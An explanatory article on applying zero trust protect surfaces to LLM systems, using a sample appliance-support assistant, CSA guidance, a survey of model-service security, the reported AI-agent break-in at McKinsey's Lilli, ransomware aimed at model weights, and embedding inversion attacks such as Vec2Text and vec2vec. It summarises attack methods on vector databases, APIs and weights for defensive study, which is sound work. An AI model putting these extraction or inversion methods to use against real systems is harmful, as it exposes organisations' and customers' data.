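# Identifying protect surfaces in LLM systems: vector databases, API endpoints, prompt interfaces and services as critical assets

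## What is a protect surface, and what are the parts of an LLM system?

A protect surface is the part of an organisation's technology that one set of zero trust policies defends. It might be a payroll database, a payment application or the directory that holds staff accounts. Zero trust is a security strategy that checks each request instead of granting users, devices or programs access because of their location.

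Older network security relied on a firewall at the network's edge, and anyone who got past it could move around inside more or less freely. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the reference text from the US standards agency NIST, compares this to an airport where passengers go through one checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area is then considered safe. Zero trust makes the trusted area as small as possible by moving the checkpoint close to the resource being protected, and passing one checkpoint does not give access through the next. Rose and colleagues trace the idea to earlier work at the US Department of Defense and at the Jericho Forum, which in 2004 publicised the case against relying on the network's edge. The name came later from John Kindervag, then an analyst at Forrester Research, who dates its introduction to fifteen years before his *Zero Trust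 at 15* (2025).

Before placing a checkpoint close to an asset, someone has to decide which assets need protecting. Kindervag calls these assets the protect surface. He contrasts it with the attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker could try to enter or affect a system. The attack surface grows with every new device and every newly found flaw. Palo Alto Networks' *Define a Protect Surface to Massively Reduce Your Attack Surface* (2018), an early statement of the argument, gives the example of Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that added almost every modern computer to the attack surface. The protect surface is supposed to be "orders of magnitude smaller" than the attack surface and always knowable.

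The first half of that is a slogan, since the article counts neither surface and the company sells equipment that would stand at the new, smaller border. "Knowable" is easier to defend, because a team can finish a list of the things it must not lose but not a list of every way in. Kindervag's *The Zero Trust Lesson Hiding Out on Alcatraz*, written for his current employer, the security firm Illumio, compares the approach to how the US Secret Service protects a visiting president. The agency starts with the president and builds outward in rings rather than securing the whole city.

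The protect surface and the attack surface can overlap. *Defining the Zero Trust Protect Surface* (Kulkarni and Roza, 2024), a paper for the industry body Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), describes the protect surface as the view from the inside out and the attack surface as the view from the outside in. Its example of overlap is a database of personal information, which deserves protection for its own sake and is also a way to reach the payment card database next to it. Several parts of a system built on a large language model (LLM) are likewise both assets to protect and routes to other assets.

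### What goes into a protect surface

Kindervag coined an acronym for the contents, DAAS, which stands for data, applications, assets and services. One such item is a DAAS element.

| Type | What it covers | Ordinary example | Example in an LLM system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Information that does the most harm if someone steals or misuses it | Payment card numbers | Customers' past conversations with a chatbot |
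| Applications | Programs that use sensitive data or control critical assets | A shop's payment application | The program that assembles the text a model receives |
| Assets | Computers and other devices | The server that hosts the card database | The server that runs a model |
| Services | Functions on which the organisation most depends | The Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names into network addresses | A gateway that relays requests to an outside model |

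Real items can fit more than one row. Data needs a "house" to live in, as Kulkarni and Roza put it, so protecting a set of records means protecting the machine that holds them. Applications also provide services. The choice of row for a borderline item matters little, as long as the item ends up in some protect surface. The scheme remains in official use. The NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Discovery Phase* (2026) has US defence organisations start by collecting information about their DAAS elements and the people and programs that use them.

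Zero trust programmes usually follow five steps, and Kindervag describes them like this:

1. Define the protect surface by identifying the DAAS elements that matter most.
2. Map the transaction flows, meaning the paths that requests and their data take between components. These show where controls should go.
3. Design the architecture from the inside out, around each protect surface.
4. Write policy that answers who, what, when, where, why and how, so that every request meets an explicit allow or deny.
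5. Monitor and maintain the system, and use what the monitoring turns up to improve it.

A team repeats the cycle for one protect surface at a time. Identifying surfaces happens mainly in the first step, but the second step can add to the list, because tracing a request can reveal parts that nobody had listed. Kulkarni and Roza warn that if a team finds an element whose purpose nobody can explain, it should not switch it off until the later steps have shown what depends on it.

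### A sample deployment

Take a company that sells household appliances online and runs a customer-support assistant on its website. It has nine parts:

- The web chat is the page where a customer who has logged in types a question and reads the answer.
- The application server is the program behind the page. It holds the system prompts, which are the company's standing instructions to the model, and it decides what text the model receives. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing LLM Backed Systems* (2024) the term for a component with this job is an orchestrator.
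- The AI gateway relays all of the company's model requests and holds its keys to the model provider.
- The outside model provider is another company, which runs the LLM on its own machines.
- The document-ingestion job is a program that runs every night. It reads the company's manuals and help pages and prepares them for searching.
- The vector database stores the prepared text along with its embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a piece of text, so the database can find passages that resemble a question in meaning even when they share no words with it.
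- The chat-log store keeps past conversations for quality checks and complaints.
- The customer database holds names, addresses and orders. The assistant reaches it as a tool, which is a function that the application server runs when the model's output contains a request for it.
- The credential store holds the service credentials: the keys, tokens and accounts that the programs above use to identify themselves to each other.

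The Cloud Security Alliance's *Systems Analysis for Zero Trust* (2024) describes how to trace a transaction through a system like this one. The team finds where transactions enter and leave, follows one through the components in between, notes which DAAS elements it touches and in what role, and then checks the network connections that carry it.

Suppose a customer asks, "Where is my dishwasher, and can I still send it back?" The night before, the ingestion job cut the returns policy into passages, sent each passage through the gateway to the provider for an embedding, and wrote the passages and embeddings into the vector database. The remaining steps are as follows.

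1. The customer's browser sends the question to the application server's API endpoint, a network address at which one program accepts requests from another. A session token comes with it, and the server uses the token to establish which customer this is.
2. The application server passes the question to the gateway. The gateway adds the company's key and forwards the question to the provider, which returns an embedding of it.
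3. The application server searches the vector database with that embedding and gets back the closest passages, among them the one on returns. Finding relevant stored text and adding it to the model's input before it answers goes by the name retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).
4. The application server puts together one long text from the system prompt, the passages, the customer's question and a description of the order-lookup tool. It sends this through the gateway to the provider.
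5. The model's first output contains no answer for the customer. It is a request to run the order lookup.
6. The application server runs the lookup. It logs in to the customer database with a service credential that it obtained from the credential store, and it reads the dishwasher order.
7. It adds the order record to the text and calls the provider again. This time the output is an answer: the dishwasher arrives on Thursday, and the customer has 30 days to return it.
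8. The application server sends the answer to the browser and writes the whole exchange to the chat-log store.

One short question has produced three calls to an outside company, a search of the vector database, a read of the customer database and a new entry in the log. The order record left the company's network in step 7. Kulkarni and Roza discuss a similar arrangement, in which an outside payroll firm holds an employer's data. The firm must secure the data as contract and regulation require, but the employer still owns it and remains accountable for it. The appliance company likewise owns and remains accountable for the data it sends to its model provider.

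In step 6, the application server logs in to the customer database, but the login does not identify the customer who is asking. If the server does not check that the order belongs to that customer, no other part of the sample will. There is a trust boundary here, a line between components that should not rely on each other without a check, and it is easy to miss when drawing the system.

The trace also shows text entering the system in two places, with customers' words coming in through the web chat and the company's documents through the ingestion job. Both end up in the same model input in step 4. Zero trust applies only in part to the web chat, because the principles set out by Rose and colleagues cover work within an organisation or with its partners and exclude anonymous members of the public. A company cannot impose its internal policies on strangers, though some policies may work for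 registered customers. The appliance company can require a login, but it cannot decide what software runs on the customer's laptop, so most of the checking has to happen behind the chat page.

### How large one surface should be

A team then has to decide how many protect surfaces these parts make, and the published guidance conflicts on this point. The National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), which advises the US president, wrote in its 2022 report on zero trust that each protect surface contains a single DAAS element. Under a strict reading, the support assistant has at least nine protect surfaces, each with its own policies.

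Two years later, Kulkarni and Roza asked readers not to take the sentence "overly literally or prescriptively". They would organise the work around a business information system, meaning an application, its data and the machines it runs on, defended together. In one of their examples, a payment application, its cardholder data and its server form a single protect surface. By that interpretation, the whole support assistant could also be a single protect surface.

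The two sides are not far apart. Kindervag is among the reviewers of the CSA paper, and the Palo Alto Networks article of 2018 had already described a surface as resting on "at least one" of the four DAAS types. Each side also accepts a drawback. Rose and colleagues point out that a checkpoint cannot apply further policy to traffic that has passed it, so a large surface leaves a large area where that traffic is not checked again. Very small surfaces avoid this, but somebody must write and maintain a policy for each one. Kulkarni and Roza leave the balance to judgement, saying that a surface should be understandable and that a team should find it easy to draw up its transaction flows, enforcement points and access policies.

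Two of their refinements settle how to divide most of the sample. They split a large system where its subsystems use dissimilar technology at different levels of risk, as with smart electricity meters inside a billing system. They also treat DNS and identity management as separate surfaces, since many business systems depend on them. The credential store and the gateway, which carries all of the company's model traffic, belong in that second group. The customer database served the company's sales and delivery staff before the chatbot existed, so it probably has a surface already. That leaves the assistant itself, which consists of the web chat, the application server, the ingestion job, the vector database and the chat logs. Whether those five can share a surface depends on how differently an attack on each would unfold. Such differences are also the reason not to treat the model and everything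 around it as a single asset.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's list for LLM systems

In March 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) applied the idea directly to LLMs in *Designing Prompt Injection-Resilient LLMs*, a short article about prompt injection. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. The article promotes a longer CSA paper, *Using Zero Trust to Secure Enterprise Information in LLM Environments*, whose draft was open for peer review until 20 December 2025.

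The article gives two different lists of protect surfaces. The list in its first step has seven entries, from critical data to services. The list in its closing summary keeps three of these and adds two new ones. The table shows where each entry appears in the support assistant.

| Entry | In which list | Where it sits in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Critical data | First | Customer records, chat logs, system prompts |
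| Applications | First | Web chat, application server, ingestion job |
| Assets | First | The machines that run the company's own components |
| Vector databases | Both | The vector database |
| API endpoints | Both | The addresses at which the application server, the gateway and the vector database accept requests |
| Prompt interfaces | Both | The web chat, and also the retrieved passages and order records that reach the model's input |
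| Services | First | The AI gateway, the credential store, the outside provider |
| Model-serving infrastructure | Summary | At the provider; the company has none of its own |
| External integrations and plugins | Summary | The connection to the provider, and any outside tool the company adds later |

The first list combines the four DAAS types with three LLM components, so its entries overlap. A vector database, for example, is both data and an application, runs on an asset, and has an API endpoint. A team therefore couldn't sort the sample cleanly into seven separate categories. The list works better as a checklist for an inventory, and the CSA's wording allows this use, since the CSA says only that protect surfaces "can include" these things. The CSA cites no incidents or measurements to support its selection.

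Neither list names the credential store or the ingestion job, although the same article warns that authentication in an LLM system often relies on a token, an API key or a service credential, and recommends separate identities for data ingestion, model serving and vector database management. In the sample system, the ingestion job can write to the vector database unattended every night, so a team that copied either list without adding to it could leave out a component that can change what the assistant tells customers.

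The paper's own framework sorts an LLM environment into five layers and covers more parts of the system. The data layer includes the vector database and the company's records. The model layer includes the model's training and its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The application layer includes prompt interfaces, APIs and user-facing programs. The infrastructure layer includes cloud machines, networks and identity systems, which is where the credential store belongs. The integration layer includes outside APIs and plugins. For the appliance company, the model layer lies entirely with the provider. A company that ran an open-weight model on its own machines would have to add an inference server, the software that loads a model and runs it to answer requests, and protect the weights itself.

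The CSA article places API endpoints and prompt interfaces "directly in the blast radius". A component's blast radius is everything an attacker can read, change or stop after taking control of it. In the sample, someone who controls the chat-log store can read, alter or delete old conversations, and the damage ends there if the store holds no credentials for anything else. Someone who controls the credential store can use every key in it to reach the customer database, the vector database and the company's account with the model provider, without breaking into each one separately. The two stores might be the same size and on the same network, so a team has to check each component's credentials and connections to work out its blast radius.

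## Why should a security team not treat the model as a single asset?

A company's list of systems may have one entry for its chatbot and name the model as the asset to protect. For the appliance company's support assistant, a policy for that entry might require customers to log in before they chat and require all text going into and out of the model to pass through a filter. Both rules are sensible, but they don't protect the nightly ingestion job, which runs with no customer present, or the chat-log store, which a thief could copy without querying the model.

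The Cloud Security Alliance advises security teams, in passing, not to treat the model as a "single monolithic asset". Different parties control the parts of an LLM system, the parts hold different things of value, and attacks on them do different kinds of damage. A control that prevents one kind of damage often has no effect on another, so one policy for "the model" leaves some parts unprotected. Much of the evidence comes from *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 120 studies of language models that companies offer as services and analyses the whole service instead of the model alone.

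### Who controls which part

Zhou and colleagues divide a model service into five layers, from training the model to using its answers. The table shows who controls each layer when a company rents a model through a provider's API and when it runs a model itself. The last column gives the nearest match among the five layers in the CSA's framework.

| Layer | What it contains | Rented model | Self-hosted model | Nearest CSA layer |
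|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model supply and customisation | Training data, weights, adapters | Provider | The company holds the weights, but usually someone else trained them | Model, data |
| Inference runtime | The software that schedules requests and runs the model | Provider | Company | Infrastructure, model |
| Interface and metering | The API that checks callers, limits their use and bills them | Provider | Company | Application |
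| Context assembly | The program that builds the model's input from system prompt, user text, documents and tool results | Company | Company | Application, data |
| Output and downstream use | Answers to users, actions by tools, text that leaves the system | Company, until the text leaves | Company, until the text leaves | Application, integration |

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that fine-tuning, meaning further training on a company's own examples, adds to a base model.

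The appliance company rents its model, so the provider controls the top three rows. The company can choose a provider and negotiate a contract, but it cannot change how the provider's software separates one customer's requests from another's. Zhou and colleagues found a similar limit among the 50 defences they examined. Customers could deploy 20 alone, but the other 30 needed the provider to act. Those 30 include every cryptographic or hardware method of guarding against the provider itself.

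A company that runs a model in-house controls the runtime and the interface and is responsible for securing them. A customer who buys through a reseller lacks that control and normally cannot verify which model the reseller is using.

The CSA's layers group components by type of technology, while Zhou and colleagues trace a request through the organisations that handle it. Their scheme, in the table's first column, has no obvious place for the credential store, and the CSA's has none for billing. A team could use the CSA's layers to check that its inventory is complete, and Zhou and colleagues' scheme to record who owns each entry.

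### Where the parties have to check each other

Zhou and colleagues place five trust boundaries in and around these layers.

- The boundary between client and interface separates whoever calls the model from the API that answers. Anything an outside caller learns passes through it, including how long each answer took.
- The boundary between tenants separates customers whose requests run on the same machines. Many providers save work by keeping the processed opening of a prompt and reusing it when another prompt starts the same way. The second answer then arrives faster, so a stranger can test guesses about someone else's prompt by timing the replies. Gu and colleagues, whose audit the review covers, found such caching at 8 of 17 commercial providers in late 2024, and 7 of the 8 shared the cache across users.
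- The boundary inside the model's input separates the system prompt, the user's words and outside content such as retrieved documents. Current models do not enforce it, since all three reach the model as one sequence of text.
- The boundary between customer and provider matters because the customer hands over data and has to take the provider's word for which model ran and how much text it processed. Another audit in the review, by Gao and colleagues in mid-2024, compared 31 endpoints serving Llama models with the weights that Meta had released. Eleven gave measurably different output.
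- The supply-chain boundary separates the provider from its own suppliers of data, software and ready-made models. One scan of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, found 91 models that ran malicious code when someone loaded them.

A company that rents its model can guard its own API keys and decide what goes into the input. But it depends on the provider to separate tenants and secure the supply chain, and it can do little more than spot-check which model the provider is running.

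A company that runs a model on its own machines doesn't share a runtime with a provider's other customers or rely on a provider's bill, but it has to manage the supply-chain risk of every model file it downloads. Securing the model would therefore mean quite different work for two companies whose chatbots look the same to a customer.

### What there is to lose

The same review sorts the things worth protecting into six classes. Here they are with examples from the support assistant.

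| Asset class | Example | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Model assets | The provider's weights and settings | Someone copies the model |
| Application assets | System prompts, descriptions of tools | A competitor reads them, or an intruder rewrites them |
| User data | Questions, order records, chat logs | Customers' personal details leak |
| Training and customisation data | The manuals and policies in the vector database | Passages leak, or false ones reach customers |
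| Behaviour | The rules the model should follow, such as which requests to refuse | The model breaks them |
| Service resources | Computing capacity, usage quota, the bill | A stranger uses them up |

Unlike the other five classes, behaviour has no storage location. It results from the weights, the system prompt and the rest of the input, so a team cannot put a login in front of it. It is also the only class that a filter on the model's input and output protects directly. A spending cap would limit the loss of service resources but would not keep anyone out of the chat logs. The logs need access rules, and perhaps a date after which the company deletes old conversations.

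Chat logs can leak even when the model works as intended. In early 2026 the researcher Jeremiah Fowler found three databases belonging to Sears Home Services, an American appliance-repair business, that had no password or encryption. According to *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), a commentary from the Wharton School, they contained 3.7 million chatbot transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings, along with customers' names, addresses and appliance details. A filter on the chatbot would not have protected this data, because anyone who found the databases could read them directly.

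### What researchers have studied

Zhou and colleagues also counted how many of their 120 studies addressed each of six security goals.

| Goal | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural integrity: the model follows its rules | 53 | 44.2% |
| Confidentiality of users and their data | 46 | 38.3% |
| Confidentiality of the model and application | 25 | 20.8% |
| Service integrity: the customer gets the model and the bill it agreed to | 7 | 5.8% |
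| Availability and cost | 5 | 4.2% |
| Accountability: people can trace outputs and audit behaviour | 5 | 4.2% |

A study can count towards several goals, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The last three goals together appear in 16 studies, or 13.3%.

Service integrity is new enough that the review had to define it. In slightly simplified notation, a service meets the definition if, for every request *x*,

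D(S(x), M(x)) ≤ ε and c(x) = π(τ(x)).

In the first condition, S(x) is the range of outputs the service produces, with their probabilities, and M(x) is the same for the model in the contract. D measures the distance between the two, and ε allows for harmless differences between machines. The second condition requires the bill, c(x), to equal the published price, π, of the tokens the service actually used, τ(x). Providers charge by the token, a word-sized piece of text. Separately, the model files must run no code beyond the declared computation. A customer who sees only single answers cannot detect a breach of either condition in the formula.

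The table counts papers, not incidents or losses, so the 44% for the model's behaviour doesn't show how much of a security budget should go there. Behaviour is convenient to study because anyone with an account can send a model prompts and score the replies, and nearly all the benchmarks measure it. Checking which model a provider runs requires reference weights or the provider's help. Probably for such reasons, none of the 50 defences deals with availability and cost, even though one attack in the review planted puzzles in retrieved documents, which made a model up to 46 times slower and added tokens to the bill of whoever paid for the request.

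The selection of studies also affects the counts, but it doesn't make the ranking more reliable. Zhou and colleagues took only a representative sample of the large literature on behaviour and tried to find everything on the less-studied goals, so the real imbalance is at least as large as the table suggests. They also left out general cloud security unrelated to running models, so an ordinary web address accidentally left without a login would hardly appear in these studies, however much damage it did.

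The neglected goals are not necessarily the most urgent. The small number of papers on billing fraud could mean that few people have looked for it or that there is little to find, so a team has to set its priorities based on its own system.

### McKinsey's Lilli

Lilli, an AI assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its own staff, launched in 2023 and handles more than 500,000 prompts a month. In an early 2025 interview with the technology news site The Stack, McKinsey's then technology chief described a system of many parts. OpenAI models turned the firm's documents into embeddings and wrote descriptive labels for them. A model from another company, Cohere, re-ranked the search results, and McKinsey's own software filtered what remained before Lilli composed an answer.

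On 28 February 2026 the security start-up CodeWall had an AI agent try to break into Lilli without a login. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, published on 9 March, reports that Lilli's API documentation was public and listed more than 200 endpoints, 22 of which accepted requests without authentication. One of the 22 recorded users' searches in a database. It handled the search text safely but copied the names of the data fields straight into its database commands, so a caller could insert their own commands. This flaw, called SQL injection, is decades old. The agent also found that Lilli would return an employee's search history without checking that the person asking was that employee. The support assistant needs the same kind of check when it looks up an order.

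CodeWall says that within two hours the agent could read and write the entire production database. It reports that the data included 46.5 million chat messages, 3.68 million chunks of documents prepared for retrieval, and 95 configurations that included system prompts and model settings. In the asset table, these are user data, customisation data and application assets, respectively. Lilli's behaviour was also at risk because its system prompts were in the same database. CodeWall says an intruder could have changed how the assistant advised McKinsey's consultants by editing a record, but does not say that anyone did.

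The agent's requests went to the database, so a filter around the model would not have stopped them. Nobody jailbroke a model (persuaded it to break its own rules). D'Angelo concludes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* (2026) that the way in was ordinary and that AI affected the size of the blast radius. D'Angelo co-founded the AI security company Promptfoo and so has products to sell, but the published facts support the conclusion.

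Separate protect surfaces might have helped, though they would not have removed the flaw. The endpoint only needed to record searches. If its database account had been limited to that, the flaw would probably not have exposed the chat messages and prompts. The prompts also need protections that a chat log does not. Wharton's commentary recommends version histories and integrity checks so that staff can notice an unauthorised change and reverse it.

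How much data the agent read is less certain. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms a vulnerability and says the firm fixed it within hours. It adds that an investigation with an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information. The statement does not mention the prompts or the number of messages.

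The fullest criticism of the claims is a March 2026 opinion piece, *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform. Here's what holds up*, whose author had no inside access. The piece says the flaw was probably real and serious, but argues that CodeWall mixed together data the agent could have reached, data it read and data it copied. CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof, so the 46.5 million may be a count of rows in a table and not of messages retrieved. In that case both companies could be telling the truth. The piece also questions the two-hour timeline and whether McKinsey's policy on reporting flaws allowed anyone to explore a live database. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that in his view it did, and that McKinsey's staff had read and amended his article before publication. Their review would lend the figures some support, but the only evidence for it is Price's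 account.

Claims like CodeWall's about 728,000 files can become exaggerated when repeated. The Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* (2026) describes a list of file names, and quotes a person close to McKinsey who said the files themselves were elsewhere and "never at risk". Wharton's commentary still says the agent gained access to 728,000 confidential files. The unauthenticated endpoints and the quick repair are well supported, but the totals are best read as the most the agent could have reached.

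### When the weights are the most valuable asset

An organisation that trains its own models has a much better reason to put the model first. Zhou and colleagues call weights and adapters the provider's most valuable assets, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security firm Irregular's summary of a 2024 report its chief executive wrote with the research institute RAND, lists 38 distinct ways to attack weights. The report sets out five security levels, for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states.

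When a company runs an open-weight model, some of the weights are harder to replace than others. Anyone can download the base model again, but an adapter trained on ten years of the company's repair records may exist nowhere else. Losing that adapter could hurt the company more than losing the server it runs on.

In July 2026 Sysdig (2026), a cloud security company, reported ransomware built to destroy trained models. The operator, which Sysdig calls JadePuffer, runs its attacks through an AI agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* reports that the ransomware targets roughly 180 file types, including several common formats for model weights. Circuit Magazine reports that Sysdig estimates the damage at $75,000 to $500,000 per affected model. That is a vendor's figure, and a good backup would bring it down a lot.

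The attack also shows why weights should not be the only protect surface. JadePuffer got in through Langflow, a tool for building LLM applications, and took over the machine through an exposed management interface. Its target list included vector indexes as well as weights. A team that had secured the model files but ignored the Langflow server would have left the attacker's entry point exposed.

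An attacker can also steal part of a model through its API. Carlini and colleagues, whose attack appears in the review by Zhou and colleagues, recovered one layer of OpenAI production models for less than $20. They sent ordinary API requests and used the word probabilities returned with the answers, a feature that providers later restricted. So even a developer who cared only about weights would need a policy for the API. Some secrets would also be useful to a thief who had no access to the weights. A later RAND report covers the ideas behind a model's training, which are spread through code, documents and conversations. Because staff know these ideas, a developer cannot confine them to a few secured servers as it can with weights.

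### When splitting goes too far

Smaller surfaces mean more policies to maintain and more borders to control. If each of the support assistant's nine parts became a surface, there would be 36 possible pairs. The dishwasher question and the nightly ingestion used nine of them. A small team can reasonably write nine rules and block everything else. Splitting each part in two would raise the number of possible pairs to 153, and many of the new borders would separate things that are always used together.

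A boundary between protect surfaces protects nothing unless technical controls enforce it. The vector database, for instance, stores each passage next to its embedding and normally returns both to the same account. Separate policies for passages and embeddings would double the paperwork, and an intruder with that account would still get both. Two components belong in one surface if the same credentials open both, one team maintains both, and an attacker who takes one automatically has the other, until someone separates them technically. If CodeWall's description is right, Lilli's messages and prompts also shared a database, but they could have been separate surfaces because they served different purposes and separate accounts could have kept them apart.

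Dividing a system can also create false confidence, because each owner may show that their own part is safe while the combination is not. Zhou and colleagues give the example of differential privacy, a training method that puts a mathematical limit on how much a model can reveal about any one record. The guarantee can fail once the model is part of a larger system, because removing duplicate training data or filtering the output can reveal information that the model itself does not. Only 7 of the 120 studies looked at more than one layer, and none tested how protections at different layers work together. With so little research, someone at the company has to be responsible for the whole transaction flow as well as for the parts.

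For the support assistant, a workable first division would group the web chat, the application server and its system prompts, since whoever controls the server controls all three. The ingestion job and the vector database could form a second surface, because both handle the company's documents and a bad entry from either changes what customers read. The chat logs should be a separate surface because they hold personal data that very few employees need to see. The gateway, the credential store and the existing customer database would each be a surface too, for a total of six. The CSA's advice to separate identities still applies inside a shared surface, so the ingestion job's account should be able to add passages but not administer the database.

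## What can an attacker take from or plant in a vector database?

An attacker who can read a vector database can take its documents, and can sometimes recover text from a copy that holds only embeddings. With write access, an attacker can plant passages that the assistant later gives customers as company policy. Neither attack requires access to the model, because both exploit how the database stores and finds text.

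### How documents become searchable

The ingestion job cuts each document into passages, usually called chunks, which are often a few hundred words long. A chunk should cover one subject, because a single embedding has to represent all of it. Many teams let neighbouring chunks overlap by a sentence or two so that a cut doesn't separate a rule from its exception. The job also stores metadata with each chunk, such as the document's name and date.

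To search, the database scores every chunk against the embedding of the customer's question, or uses an index to find the likely best ones without checking them all. It returns the *k* chunks with the highest scores. The usual score, according to Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, is cosine similarity:

cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖)

Here q and c are the embedding vectors of the question and a chunk. Their dot product, q · c, is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, and ‖q‖ and ‖c‖ are their lengths. The score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so it ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means they point the same way.

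Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. A customer asks how to get a refund for a dishwasher, and the question's embedding is (1, 0). The database holds a chunk on the 30-day return period at (0.8, 0.6) and a chunk on how the company pays refunds at (0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1, so the scores are 0.8 and 0.6. If *k* is 2, both chunks go into the model's input.

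Some systems add a reranker, a second model that processes the question together with each of perhaps 50 retrieved chunks and keeps the best three or five. It ranks relevance more accurately than the cosine score but takes longer. Neither the cosine search nor the reranker checks who wrote a chunk or who is allowed to read it.

### Getting text back from embeddings

In most RAG systems, an attacker can read the text stored next to the embeddings, as an intruder could have done with Lilli's document chunks. Embedding inversion, which recovers text from embeddings alone, matters when the text isn't stored with them. Some companies send only embeddings to a hosted database and keep the documents in-house. Others delete the text to comply with privacy rules but keep the embeddings, believing them to be anonymous.

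They are not anonymous, because an embedding has to preserve what a text is about for the search to work. It isn't encrypted either. No secret key is involved, so anyone with access to the same embedding model can embed a guess and see how close it comes to the stolen vector. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, automated the guessing with a method called Vec2Text:

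1. A model that has learned from millions of texts and their embeddings makes a first guess at the hidden text.
2. The attacker embeds the guess with the victim's embedding model.
3. A second model receives the guess, its embedding, the stolen embedding and the difference between the two, and writes a corrected guess.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3, for up to 50 rounds in the main experiments.

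Vec2Text exactly recovered 92% of 32-token passages, or about two dozen words each, from embeddings made with GTR-base, an openly available model. The training data is cheap to get. Morris and colleagues estimated that embedding five million 70-token documents with OpenAI's service would cost $35 at 2023 prices.

Longer texts are much harder to recover exactly. For OpenAI's ada-002 model, the exact recovery rate fell from 60.9% for texts of about 32 tokens to 8% for texts of about 81, so an attacker is unlikely to recover a chunk of several hundred words verbatim. But partial recovery can still do harm. Vec2Text reproduced only 26% of 32-token excerpts from clinical notes exactly, but it recovered 89% of the full patient names, which were fake names that other researchers had inserted.

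The OpenAI figures are less certain than those for GTR-base. A reproduction study, *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), matched the GTR-base result, at 94%, but recovered only 4.8% of the short OpenAI passages, compared with 60.9% in the original study.

Newer evidence suggests that very short texts can still be recovered from commercial embeddings. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal*, trained Vec2Text for two current commercial models and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, roughly a dozen words. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones, ignoring capitalization. With Mistral's model, it recovered 18.5% and 31.6%. The health texts were questions to a chatbot, not medical records, and stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made them easier to recover.

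Those rates come from a single training run and at most five rounds of correction. The rate for GTR-base was at most 14.8% here, compared with 92% in 2023. The test texts also differed, but much of the gap is probably due to the less extensive search, so an attacker who searched longer might do better.

Other recent attacks need less preparation. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, use no training data from the victim. An ordinary LLM proposes the next word, and the attacker embeds the candidates with a local model. A few of them also go to the victim's embedding model, which gives pairs of local embeddings eᵢ and victim embeddings ẽᵢ. From these pairs the attacker finds the matrix W that minimises

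Σ ‖eᵢW − ẽᵢ‖² + λ‖W‖².

The first term makes W translate local embeddings into the victim's format, and the second keeps W's entries small so that it doesn't overfit a handful of pairs. The attacker can then score the remaining candidates without sending them to the victim. The recovered text is rough, and Kim and colleagues gave the older methods just 1,000 training pairs, so their comparison shows an advantage only for attackers with little training data. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) also avoids the repeated queries and reconstructs text from the vector alone.

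An attacker may not know which model produced the embeddings. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to translate embeddings from an unknown model into those of a known one, so the attacker can then use an inversion tool built for the known model. The method, vec2vec, works because different models tend to arrange texts in similar patterns, even though the numbers themselves don't match. It learns to line up these patterns, partly by checking that an embedding translated into the other model's format and back ends up where it started.

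Vec2vec needs many stolen embeddings. In one test, 50,000 from the unknown model worked almost as well as a million, but 10,000 gave poor translations. An attacker would therefore get enough embeddings from a large firm's archive but not from a small company's help pages. The headline result, that inversion revealed something about up to 80% of emails, comes from a test of 50 emails on the most favourable pair of models, with GPT-4o judging whether the output leaked any information.

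| Attack | What the attacker needs besides stolen embeddings | Length of text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, GTR-base | Queries to the embedding model, 5 million training texts | 32 tokens | 92% exact |
| Morris and colleagues, OpenAI ada-002 | Queries, a large set of training texts | About 81 tokens | 8% exact |
| Elaasar and Lopes, OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Queries, about 8.8 million training texts | 60–80 characters | 24.5% exact for general instructions, 47.4% for health-related ones |
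| Kim and colleagues, OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Queries only | Up to 32 tokens recovered | Partial: word overlap of about 38 on a scale of 100 |
| Jha and colleagues | No access to the original model, but tens of thousands of its embeddings | Emails | Some information from up to 80% of 50 emails |

Keeping the embedding model's name secret gives little protection. Raelijohn and colleagues identified the model behind a search system by sending it chosen queries and looking only at which documents came back. The method works only if the documents are public and the model is on the attacker's list of candidates. Both conditions are realistic for a help-page chatbot.

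One proposal for disguising embeddings multiplies every one by a secret factor. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that a thief can undo this by rescaling each vector to length 1, since the factor changes a vector's length but not its direction.

Random noise protects embeddings better. In the tests by Morris and colleagues, a small amount cut their reconstruction score to 13% of its original value and reduced search quality by about 2%. But Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, trained a model to remove the noise before inverting, and raised the score by about 154% over Vec2Text on the same noisy embeddings. The attacker has to know how strong the noise is, but can estimate it to within about 1% by submitting one text ten times if the embedding service adds fresh noise to each answer. Noise therefore makes inversion harder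 but doesn't make a leaked copy safe, so a company should protect embeddings as it protects the text and delete both together.

### Planting a passage

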